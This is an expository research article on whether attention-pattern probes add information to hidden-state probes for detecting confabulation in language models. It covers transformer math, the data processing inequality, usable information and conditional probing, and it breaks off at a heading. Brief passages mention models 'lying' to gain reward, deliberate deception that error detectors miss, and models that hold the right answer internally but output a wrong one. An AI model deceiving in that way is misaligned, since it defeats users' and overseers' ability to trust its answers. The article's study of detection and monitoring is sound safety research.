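# Attention-based probes versus hidden-state probes for detecting confabulation in language models

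## Confabulation, hidden states, attention patterns and probes

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and some of what it generates is false. Researchers try to catch these errors with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes as it runs, without changing the model. Many probes use the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token after each layer. Others use its attention patterns, the weights that set how much each token draws on itself and on earlier tokens. It is not obvious whether attention patterns contain any sign of factual error that hidden states lack.

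*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives a typical error. Asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong actor, although the correct answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in its training data. A probe can use two kinds of internal data from the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated any of the answer. The first is the token's hidden states, which are 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, one from before the first layer and one from after each of the 28 layers. The second is the attention weights in every layer, which show how much the last token drew on earlier tokens such as "1968" or "Actor". Neither directly indicates that an answer is wrong, so a probe has to look across hundreds of questions for a regularity that separates wrong answers from right ones,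 if one exists.

### What counts as confabulation

Confabulation is fluent output that is false or made up, and that a model produces without the knowledge to support it. The word comes from psychiatry. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) quotes a clinical definition in which a patient produces a false memory without meaning to deceive anyone. Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", which suggests that the model has sensory experiences. But Sui and colleagues point out that many papers use the two words interchangeably, and that those that define confabulation define it differently.

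The narrowest definition is probably the one in Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues' *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), where a confabulation is an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and at other times G12D, under identical instructions. A 2024 blog post with the same title from OATML, the Oxford group behind the work, suggests testing for arbitrariness by asking the same question again with a different seed and seeing whether the answer changes. By this test, an error that the model learned from bad training data and repeats every time is not a confabulation, and neither is a systematic failure of reasoning.

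In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) study whether a model produces made-up facts about an entity it has not learned about. When they asked Llama 3 for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", a disease that does not exist, it listed unexplained headaches, migraines and facial pain. They distinguish this from factual errors about things the model has learned.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, use "confabulation" for fluent but incorrect content in general, though not quite consistently. At one point they attribute it to insufficient knowledge, and at another they apply the word to errors that a misleading passage causes in a model that previously had the right answer. In one of their demonstrations, the prompt contained the false claim that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election, and the model adopted the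 name.

Four kinds of wrong answer show how far these definitions pull apart:

| Wrong answer | Farquhar and colleagues | Ardoin and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug target that changes from one sample to the next | Yes | Only if the drug is unknown to the model | Yes |
| A popular misconception, repeated every time | No | No | Yes |
| Symptoms of an invented disease | Only if they vary on re-asking | Yes | Yes |
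| A false name copied from a misleading passage | Only if it varies on re-asking | No | Yes |

The Best Actor answer is a confabulation by the broad definition. It is unclear whether it also meets the narrow one, because Kazei had the model pick its most probable next token at every step. The model will therefore give the same name every time, and only random sampling would show whether the name is arbitrary. Kazei defines confabulation as a reconstruction that the model does not recognise as wrong. This is hard to check directly, and in practice Kazei counts every wrong answer that is not a refusal as a confabulation.

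Contextual hallucination is a separate failure in which the output departs from a text supplied in the prompt, whether or not the output is true of the world. If an article gives the wrong year for an election and a model's summary gives the right one, the summary is true but still a contextual hallucination. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term a little more narrowly, for cases where the prompt contains the correct facts and the model still gets them wrong. A closed-book question, which the model must answer from memory, comes with no text to depart from. This makes a large difference for attention, because researchers can measure how much weight the model put on a supplied passage, but when it answers a closed-book question it can attend only to the instructions, the question and whatever it has already written.

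Lying is different again, since a liar has the right answer and gives another one on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues exclude cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and OATML warns that their method will not catch deliberate deception. Some errors fall between lying and ignorance. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common human misconceptions. A probe on the model's internal activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate at telling true answers from false ones than the model was at generating true ones. The model therefore had some information about the right answer that did not reach its output. A dataset that labels answers only as right or wrong mixes such cases with confabulations caused by ignorance.

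### Inside one transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of similar layers. Take one layer and one attention head in it. Let $x_i$ be the hidden state of the token at position $i$ as it enters the layer, a vector of $d$ numbers. The head has three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which training has fixed, and it multiplies hidden states by them to get a query, a key and a value:

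$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

Each of these vectors has $d_h$ numbers, usually far fewer than $d$. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ serve only to work out how well the two tokens match. The value is the content that will move from $j$ to $i$ if they do. The head then computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each pair and turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$ with a function called softmax:

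$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and the key point the same way, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ stops the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. The sum runs over positions $m$ up to $i$ because a token in these models cannot draw on later ones. The resulting weights $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{ii}$ are positive and add up to one, and they are the head's attention pattern at token $i$.

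For example, if a token can attend to three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The head's output $o_i$ is the average of the values under these weights:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

A layer has $H$ heads, each with its own matrices and its own pattern. Writing $o_i^h$ for the output of head $h$, and $W_O^h$ for the matrix that turns that output back into a vector of $d$ numbers, the layer adds all the outputs to the hidden state it started from. It then adds the result of a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which treats each token separately:

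$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h o_i^h, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i')$$

These formulas leave out some rescaling steps. The vector $x_i^{\text{next}}$ is the hidden state after the layer, and it goes into the next layer as the new $x_i$. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel between a model's components across layers and positions. Queries and keys are also computed from it, so the hidden states that enter a layer determine its attention patterns.

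The pattern $a$ contains no content. A weight of 0.67 on the token "1968" is the same whether the value vector at that token carries useful information about the film year or none. The output $o$ does carry content, but it combines the weights with the values, and one generally cannot recover the weights from $o$ alone.

Doubling the length of a text doubles the number of hidden states but roughly quadruples the number of attention weights. Llama-2-7B, an older open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. On a text of 100 tokens, each head produces 5,050 weights, and the whole model produces more than five million. These weights have to be summarized before a simple classifier can be fitted to them, and the choice of summary largely determines what the classifier can detect.

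### Building a probe

Kazei's experiment began with 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Some were easy, some were obscure, and some were about events after the model's training data ends. Qwen3-1.7B responded to all of them, and a judge sorted the responses into 235 correct answers, 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals.

A probe trained on a judge's labels can learn the judge's mistakes. Here, Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers under a separate prompt. A second system with web search graded the same answers more strictly, and the two agreed at a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Other groups also use language models as judges. Ardoin and colleagues checked theirs against human annotators and found 95% accuracy. Labels can also be broader than a study's definition of confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent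 errors from their definition, but in their main tests they score a detector on whether it predicts any incorrect answer.

The next step is to choose the features, which are the numbers the probe takes as input. Kazei uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. Other choices are the hidden state at the last token of the answer, or an average over several tokens. An attention-pattern probe would use the attention weights $a_{ij}$ instead, and the rest of the procedure could stay the same.

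The classifier is usually logistic regression. If $z$ is the vector of features for one answer, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight per feature, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probe gives high $p$ to the answers with the label "wrong" and low $p$ to the others.

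With 2,048 features and only a few hundred answers, some $w$ is likely to separate the training examples by luck. To guard against this, Kazei puts all features on a common scale before fitting and uses principal component analysis to compress them to the 16 directions along which they vary most. Kazei also tests the probe only on questions left out of its training data, by splitting the data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been tested. The scaling and compression are also computed from the training parts alone, so the test questions don't influence them.

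A probe may score well on held-out data without relying on the model's inner workings. For example, questions that mention a recent year are harder for the model, and a classifier can learn this from the question alone. Kazei therefore also trains classifiers on features of the prompt, such as its words, length and domain, and measures how much the hidden state adds to the best of them. It added 7.4 percentage points of accuracy for telling refusals from wrong answers on Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.4 for telling correct answers from the rest, which is within the variation between the five test parts. Few studies of probes run this control, and without it a high score is hard to interpret.

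### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is much larger than the other. In Kazei's data, 549 answers were either refusals or wrong, and a classifier that labels them all wrong is 73% accurate. Most papers on error detection therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

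Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right answers, while those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than only the two at 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78.

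AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores would leave it at 0.78, although a rule that flags everything above 0.5 would then flag nothing. An engineer therefore can't tell from a good AUROC where to set the threshold for flagging, or whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of error.

Farquhar and colleagues averaged results over 30 combinations of task and model. Logistic regression on the final hidden state scored 0.687, while their own method, which samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread, scored 0.790. Scores on training and held-out data can differ by as much as scores between methods. Chuang and colleagues trained hidden-state classifiers to detect contextual hallucinations in spans of text. These classifiers scored 1.00 on their training data and between 0.83 and 0.92 on held-out examples from the same task.

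### Three things called "attention probes"

The phrase "attention probe" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a reader who takes one for another will misread the evidence.

An attention-pattern probe uses only features computed from the attention weights $a_{ij}$. For each head, Chuang and colleagues take the average weight on tokens of the supplied text and divide it by the sum of that average and the average weight on tokens the model has already generated. This gives 1,024 numbers per token for Llama-2-7B, which they average over a span of text and feed to logistic regression. More recent detectors, such as the one in *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), use much more of the pattern. *LEMON* treats the tokens as nodes in a graph, with the attention weights from all layers and heads on the edges. Its detector also uses the probabilities of the generated tokens,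 so its results do not isolate what attention contributes.

A probe on head outputs takes $o_i^h$, the vector that a head assembles from the values. Li and colleagues trained one such probe for every head in LLaMA-7B, each of the form $\sigma(\theta \cdot o_i^h)$, where $\theta$ is a learned vector. Each probe used the head's output at the last token of a question joined to a candidate answer. They trained the probes on four fifths of 5,918 such pairs from TruthfulQA and tested them on the rest. Many heads gave results no better than chance, but the best, the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy. This shows that information about truth passes through particular heads. It doesn't show whether the attention weights alone would reveal that information, because a head's output also includes the content of the tokens it draws on.

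An attention-pooling probe is a hidden-state probe. The name refers to the way the probe combines tokens. Instead of using the last token or a plain average, it learns its own weighting:

$$f = \sum_j \alpha_j \, (\theta_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{\theta_q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_m e^{\theta_q \cdot x_m}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ at some chosen layer, and $\theta_q$ and $\theta_v$ are vectors that the probe learns from the labelled examples. The formula uses the same softmax as an attention head, which is presumably how the name arose, but the probe computes the weights $\alpha_j$ itself. *Attention probes*, by the research group EleutherAI, explains that the probe learns one query for the whole text, so each token gets a single score, whereas a real head has a score for every pair of tokens. When EleutherAI trained such a probe on short biographies, the probe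 put its weight on words related to gender. That pattern reflects the task the researchers set, and the language model's own heads may have done something quite different with the same text.

This last meaning seems to be the usual one in work on monitoring deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses "attention probe" this way for detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also uses the term in this sense.

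Of these detectors, only the attention-pattern probe takes the model's attention pattern as input, and a paper's title doesn't reliably show which kind of detector it uses. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) collect the hidden states of the last answer token from every layer, treat them as a sequence, and run a separate small transformer over it. The attention in the title is the probe's own attention between layers. One of their baselines, labelled "AH" for attention heads, uses head outputs, following Li and colleagues. Neither detector takes the language model's attention weights as input.

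## What it means for attention to carry extra information

An attention-pattern probe is worth building only if attention weights provide information that the probe could not get from hidden states. The model computes the weights from the hidden states, so an observer with every hidden state and unlimited computing power would learn nothing more from the weights. A logistic regression trained on a few hundred answers is very far from that observer, so the weights may still help it.

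### The argument that attention adds nothing

The argument has two premises. One is that a layer's attention weights are a fixed function of the hidden states that enter it. Putting the formulas for queries and keys into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) writes the score in this way, with the two matrices merged into one. Only the hidden states in this formula vary from one text to the next. Many models also use a fixed rule to adjust the score for the positions of the two tokens, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) includes a term for this. Let $X$ be the hidden states of all tokens entering the layer, and $A$ be all of the layer's attention weights. Then $A = g(X)$ for some fixed function $g$.

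The other premise is that applying a fixed function to data cannot add information about anything. Let $Y$ be the label of an answer, right or wrong. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and it is one bit if right and wrong are equally likely. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who has $X$, and the difference between the two is the mutual information:

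$$I(Y; X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The data processing inequality states that $I(Y; g(X)) \le I(Y; X)$ for any function $g$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied it to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Features $g(X)$ computed from a representation $X$ can lose information about the label $Y$ but never gain any.

Now take an observer who already has $X$, and ask how much $A$ would further reduce the uncertainty. This quantity is the conditional mutual information:

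$$I(Y; A \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, A) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X) = 0$$

The middle step holds because the observer can compute $A$ from $X$, so being given $A$ as well adds no information. The same is true in every layer.

In principle, one hidden state may be enough to recover every attention weight. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved under mild conditions that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that were identical. The last-token state therefore identifies the whole prompt, and someone who knows the prompt can rerun the model to get the weights.

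But this reasoning would make hidden-state probes as redundant as attention-pattern probes. The 2020 paper by Pimentel and colleagues also showed that the hidden states of a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. Similarly, whether an answer is wrong depends on the question, the answer and the facts, so an ideal observer could judge it from the text alone. Hidden-state probes are still useful in practice because the model has already processed the text in ways that a small classifier could not. Attention weights might be useful for the same reason.

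### Where real probes fall short of the ideal

Most probes do not have all of $X$. Kazei's probe takes the hidden state of one token at one layer. The simplest probe in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) takes an average over all layers and tokens. An attention weight $a_{ij}$ depends on a pair of tokens, and a probe that has only $x_i$ does not have $x_j$.

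The theorem about last-token states does not help much here, because the differences that identify a prompt can be tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two last-token states that Nikolaou and colleagues found were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Their algorithm for recovering a prompt also needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave recovery from the last position's state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the problem as having a single correct solution that is hard to compute efficiently.

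A linear probe is also limited because it can only add up its inputs with fixed weights. The attention score multiplies the components of one hidden state by those of another, so it is quadratic in the hidden states, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) points out. The softmax then adds exponentials and a division. A linear probe would need the products as inputs to reproduce the score. With hidden states of 2,048 numbers, as in Qwen3-1.7B, that means about 4.2 million products for each pair of tokens.

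A more flexible probe can compute products, but it has to learn which ones matter from a limited number of labelled answers. This limit can affect which input gives better results. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues trained neural networks to predict parts of speech from either the hidden states of BERT, an earlier transformer, or fixed word vectors that ignore context. A BERT state identifies its word, so the word vectors are a function of the hidden states and cannot contain more information. Yet the word vectors did better by 0.13 bits in Turkish and 0.11 in Tamil, which the researchers attribute to the finite training set. Attention weights could outperform hidden states for the same reason, because the probe would not have to learn to reconstruct them.

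### Different weights, same output

A simple example shows how an attention pattern can disappear from the hidden states that come after it. Suppose a token attends to two earlier tokens that have the same value vector $v$. In one text the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and in another they are 0.1 and 0.9. The head's output is the same in both:

$$0.9\,v + 0.1\,v = v = 0.1\,v + 0.9\,v$$

No probe on this output can distinguish the two texts, however flexible it is, but a probe on the weights can. Two tokens can have equal values and still receive different attention weights because keys and values come from different matrices. The example is consistent with the determinism argument because the two source tokens have different keys, so they must have had different hidden states when they entered the layer, and the difference is lost only in the head's output.

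Exactly equal value vectors would be a coincidence in a trained model, but nearly equal ones also make the output almost insensitive to the attention weights. If two tokens had the single numbers 1.00 and 1.01 as values, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give an output of 1.001, and swapping the weights would give 1.009. Each weight changes by 0.8, but the output changes by only 0.008. Weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero also has little effect on the output, which may matter for attention sinks, the tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their meaning.

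In long texts the values don't even have to be similar. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that if a text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have numbers, plus one, then infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. To see why, change each weight $a_j$ by a small amount $\delta_j$. The output stays the same if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

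where the second condition keeps the total weight at one. With value vectors of $d_h$ numbers, these are $d_h + 1$ equations. A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ unknowns, so there are always solutions other than zero if $n > d_h + 1$, and small enough ones keep every weight positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers. On a text of 128 tokens, there are therefore at least 63 independent directions in which a head's weights could change without any effect on its output.

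The head could not produce some of these alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) excludes those, which makes the problem smaller, but *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) still considers it a real one for relatively long inputs. Brunner and colleagues also removed the part of BERT's attention that has no effect on the output, and what was left resembled the original weights less and less as texts got longer. For example, the raw weights in the middle layers peak on a separator token, but this peak disappeared after the removal. An attention-pattern probe may thus be using weights that had no influence on the answer, although they could still correlate with errors.

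### A match that a linear probe cannot see

The next example shows what a linear probe misses even when it has the right hidden states. Suppose the hidden states of two tokens are single numbers, $x$ and $y$, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The later token's query is $x$, the earlier token's key is $y$, and the model's answer is wrong whenever $xy = -1$. For instance, $x$ could mark whether a question asks about a film or a novel, and $y$ whether the title in the question is a film's or a novel's, so that the model errs when the two don't match.

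A linear probe gives each case the score $w_1 x + w_2 y + b$. The two right answers get $b + (w_1 + w_2)$ and $b - (w_1 + w_2)$, and the two wrong ones get $b + (w_1 - w_2)$ and $b - (w_1 - w_2)$. Both pairs of scores are centred on $b$. Whichever pair is more spread out, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one in two of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.5 whatever weights the probe learns.

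Now let the head choose between the token with key $y$ and another token with a score of 0. Its weight on the token with key $y$ is

$$a = \frac{e^{xy}}{e^{xy} + e^{0}}$$

| $x$ | $y$ | Answer | Score $xy$ | Attention weight $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Right | +1 | 0.731 |
| −1 | −1 | Right | +1 | 0.731 |
| +1 | −1 | Wrong | −1 | 0.269 |
| −1 | +1 | Wrong | −1 | 0.269 |

A rule that flags any attention weight below 0.5 makes no mistakes. The hidden states are also sufficient, because a small neural network on $x$ and $y$ can do equally well. It needs only two hidden units, $\max(0, x - y)$ and $\max(0, y - x)$, whose sum is 2 when the states differ and 0 when they match. The network needs both states because, given only $x$ or only $y$, right and wrong answers are equally likely and no probe can beat chance.

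In a real model, the head then adds its output to the later token's hidden state, which can make the attention weight redundant. If the value is 1 at the token with key $y$ and 0 at the other token, the output is $a$, and a linear probe on the next hidden state may well recover it. If the two values are equal, the output does not depend on $a$. So attention weights should help a hidden-state probe most when a head has computed a relevant match but little of the result has reached the later hidden states.

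### Usable information

Ordinary mutual information doesn't account for these differences between probes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that does in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to anyone who can't break it.

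Their measure is relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor $f$ takes the input $X$ and returns a probability for every possible label, and $f[X](Y)$ is the probability it gives to the true one. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the set can reach, and usable information is the amount by which the input lowers that penalty:

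$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for no input. The set of predictors must include some that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If the set includes every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. For smaller sets, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and a computation such as decryption can create usable information.

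In the example with $x$ and $y$, the best logistic regression on the two states assigns every answer a 50% chance of being wrong. Its penalty is one bit, the same as with no input, so the usable information is zero. With the attention weight as input, a logistic regression can get arbitrarily close to certainty, so the usable information is one bit. If $\mathcal{V}$ is instead the set of neural networks with two hidden units, both inputs provide one bit. Whether attention carries extra information therefore depends on the kind of probe.

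A richer set of probes narrows the gap between hidden states and attention, but it can also make estimates of usable information less accurate. Xu and colleagues bounded the error in estimating usable information from $N$ examples. The bound typically falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and is larger for more complex sets of predictors.

### Conditional probing

Attention can add information to hidden states even when a probe trained on attention scores lower than one trained on hidden states. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) calls comparing the two scores baselined probing and explains how it can mislead. Suppose a representation encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open, as "love" does. It would score badly because most words are unambiguous, even though it supplies the information that the word alone doesn't. Likewise, an attention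 feature that catches only one wrong answer in ten will score poorly on its own, but it is valuable if a hidden-state probe misses those same answers.

Their alternative is to give both probes the baseline. With $h$ for the hidden-state features and $a$ for the attention features, the gain from attention is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([h; a]) - \mathrm{Perf}([h; 0])$$

where the brackets join two lists of features into one, and the zeros fill the places where the attention features would be. If performance is the negative of the average penalty in bits, this difference estimates the conditional usable information:

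$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(a \to Y \mid h) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h, a)$$

In the example with $x$ and $y$, where $h$ consists of both states, attention gives logistic regressions one bit of extra information, although the ordinary conditional mutual information is zero.

Conditional probing and baselined probing led Hewitt and colleagues to different conclusions about RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already in the input word embeddings decayed, and that the rest persisted into deeper layers.

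Papers on error detection mostly report gains in AUROC, which do not estimate usable information. A probe can provide more usable information by giving better probabilities without changing how it ranks the answers, which leaves AUROC unchanged. The framework also deliberately ignores how many examples a probe needs to learn. That is reasonable for studying what a model represents, but the number of examples matters for detecting confabulation, because labelled answers are scarce and a signal that a probe can learn from 300 examples is more useful than one that takes 30,000.

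### What a fair comparison needs

Conditional probing supplies the core of a fair test, and the objections above suggest some additions. At least five probes seem necessary:

| Input to the probe | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | The score that attention has to improve on |
| Attention features | Shows whether attention contains any sign of error |
| Hidden states and attention features | Shows whether attention adds to hidden states |
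| Hidden states and shuffled attention features | Shows what extra inputs do by themselves |
| Hidden states at several positions, in a probe that can multiply them | Shows whether a better hidden-state probe would have been enough |

Shuffling gives each answer the attention features of another randomly chosen answer, in both the training and test data. The features keep their number and range but lose their connection to the label. Extra inputs can change a probe's score even when they add no information about the label, for example by changing which directions survive a compression step. Real attention features should therefore beat both the shuffled ones and the hidden states alone. Beating the shuffled ones is not enough, because irrelevant inputs usually make a probe worse. Shuffling only among answers of similar length can also help. Attention weights get smaller on average as a text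 gets longer, so a probe may be using them to measure length, and this kind of shuffling preserves that information.

All the probes must use the same answers, labels and data splits, and read the model's state at the same moment, either before or after it answers. They also need the same amount of tuning, especially in the choice of layer. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a trained attention probe on a vision-language model scored 0.725, compared with 0.620 for a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state and 0.956 for a probe on the best layer's. Training must be equal too, but *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares trained hidden-state probes with an untrained measure of how spread out attention is. The added input must be attention weights only, which excludes the detectors in *EnsemHalDet*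 (2026), because they use head outputs, and the gain that Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) report in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, because it comes from fusing several signals at once.

Research on sparse autoencoders is a good precedent. These networks rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, few of them active at a time. Like attention weights, the features are a fixed function of hidden states. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features improve probes on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard kinds of probe. Adding probes trained on sparse autoencoder features to the options did not, on average, raise the score on separate test data.

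More than half of the autoencoder features' apparent advantage came from giving them more tokens than the baseline. When both used only the last token, the features won on 2.2% of tasks. When the features came from all tokens and the baseline still used only the last one, they won on 19.6%. That figure dropped to 8.7% when the baseline also pooled over tokens. It is easy to make the same unequal comparison with attention-pattern probes, because every attention weight involves two tokens.

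An attention-pooling probe is the usual way to let a hidden-state probe use many tokens, and it seems to help. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), such probes predicted hallucinations from the prompt better than linear ones did. But an attention-pooling probe is not quite the baseline the test needs, because it never multiplies one token's state by another's. If it pools $x$ and $y$ from the example above, both wrong answers get the same score, which always lies between the scores of the two right answers, so its AUROC is still 0.5.

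A probe structured like an attention head does not have this limitation. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) built one with its own trainable query and key matrices and used it to predict which words in a sentence depend on which. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree, and the probe extracted up to 28.0 of them from BERT's hidden states. A version that used one matrix for both queries and keys extracted only 23 bits. None of BERT's own heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees, so a trained probe can find relations between tokens that the model's attention patterns do not show.

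If a probe built like an attention head and trained on hidden states matched the combination of hidden states and attention, the attention weights would have supplied a computation that simpler probes cannot do, but no information missing from the hidden states. The attention weights might still be worth using, because a single probe of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B, with queries and keys of 128 numbers each, would have about 524,000 parameters to learn, and Kazei had only 784 questions.

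## Reading factual error from hidden states

Attention weights can improve on hidden states only where the hidden-state probe still makes mistakes, so a comparison should start with how accurate that probe can be. Its accuracy depends on the choice of layer, token or combination of tokens, and type of classifier. It also depends on whether the model wrote the training answers itself or read answers written by someone else.

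### The first probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, SAPLMA, to predict from a language model's hidden states whether a statement is true. SAPLMA classified 71% to 83% of statements correctly on average, depending on the language model. The statements came without supporting text, so the language model could draw only on what it had learned in training.

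Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) suggested that detecting false statements from hidden states does not require a neural network probe. The hidden states of simple true and false statements formed two groups that a flat boundary could separate. A probe that used only the difference between the two groups' averages generalized to new datasets about as well as other probes did.

Both studies mainly used statements that the researchers supplied. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) studied errors that a model makes as it writes. Llama-2-13B summarized news articles, continued conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the shortest spans that departed from the source, so the errors are contextual hallucinations. The researchers then trained probes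 to flag responses that contained these errors.

They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that really contain a hallucination with the share of hallucinated responses that the probe flags:

| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags at the best rate | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Probability of the response | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
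| Expert human | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Best single-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Probes from all layers combined | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Random flagging scores well on dialogue because 70% of those replies contained a hallucination, so the gain on news summaries is the most impressive. The researchers also ran the responses through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. Detection was about as good, although neither model had generated the text. At least part of the signal therefore probably comes from comparing the response with its source, not from the original model's uncertainty during generation.

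In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in the hidden states at the exact answer tokens. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a large coastal city", the exact answer is "Sydney", and a probe on the final token reads the hidden state several words too late. They also described cases in which a model encodes the right answer but gives a wrong one. Their detectors transferred poorly between tasks that require different skills, and later studies have confirmed this problem.

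### When a linear probe is enough

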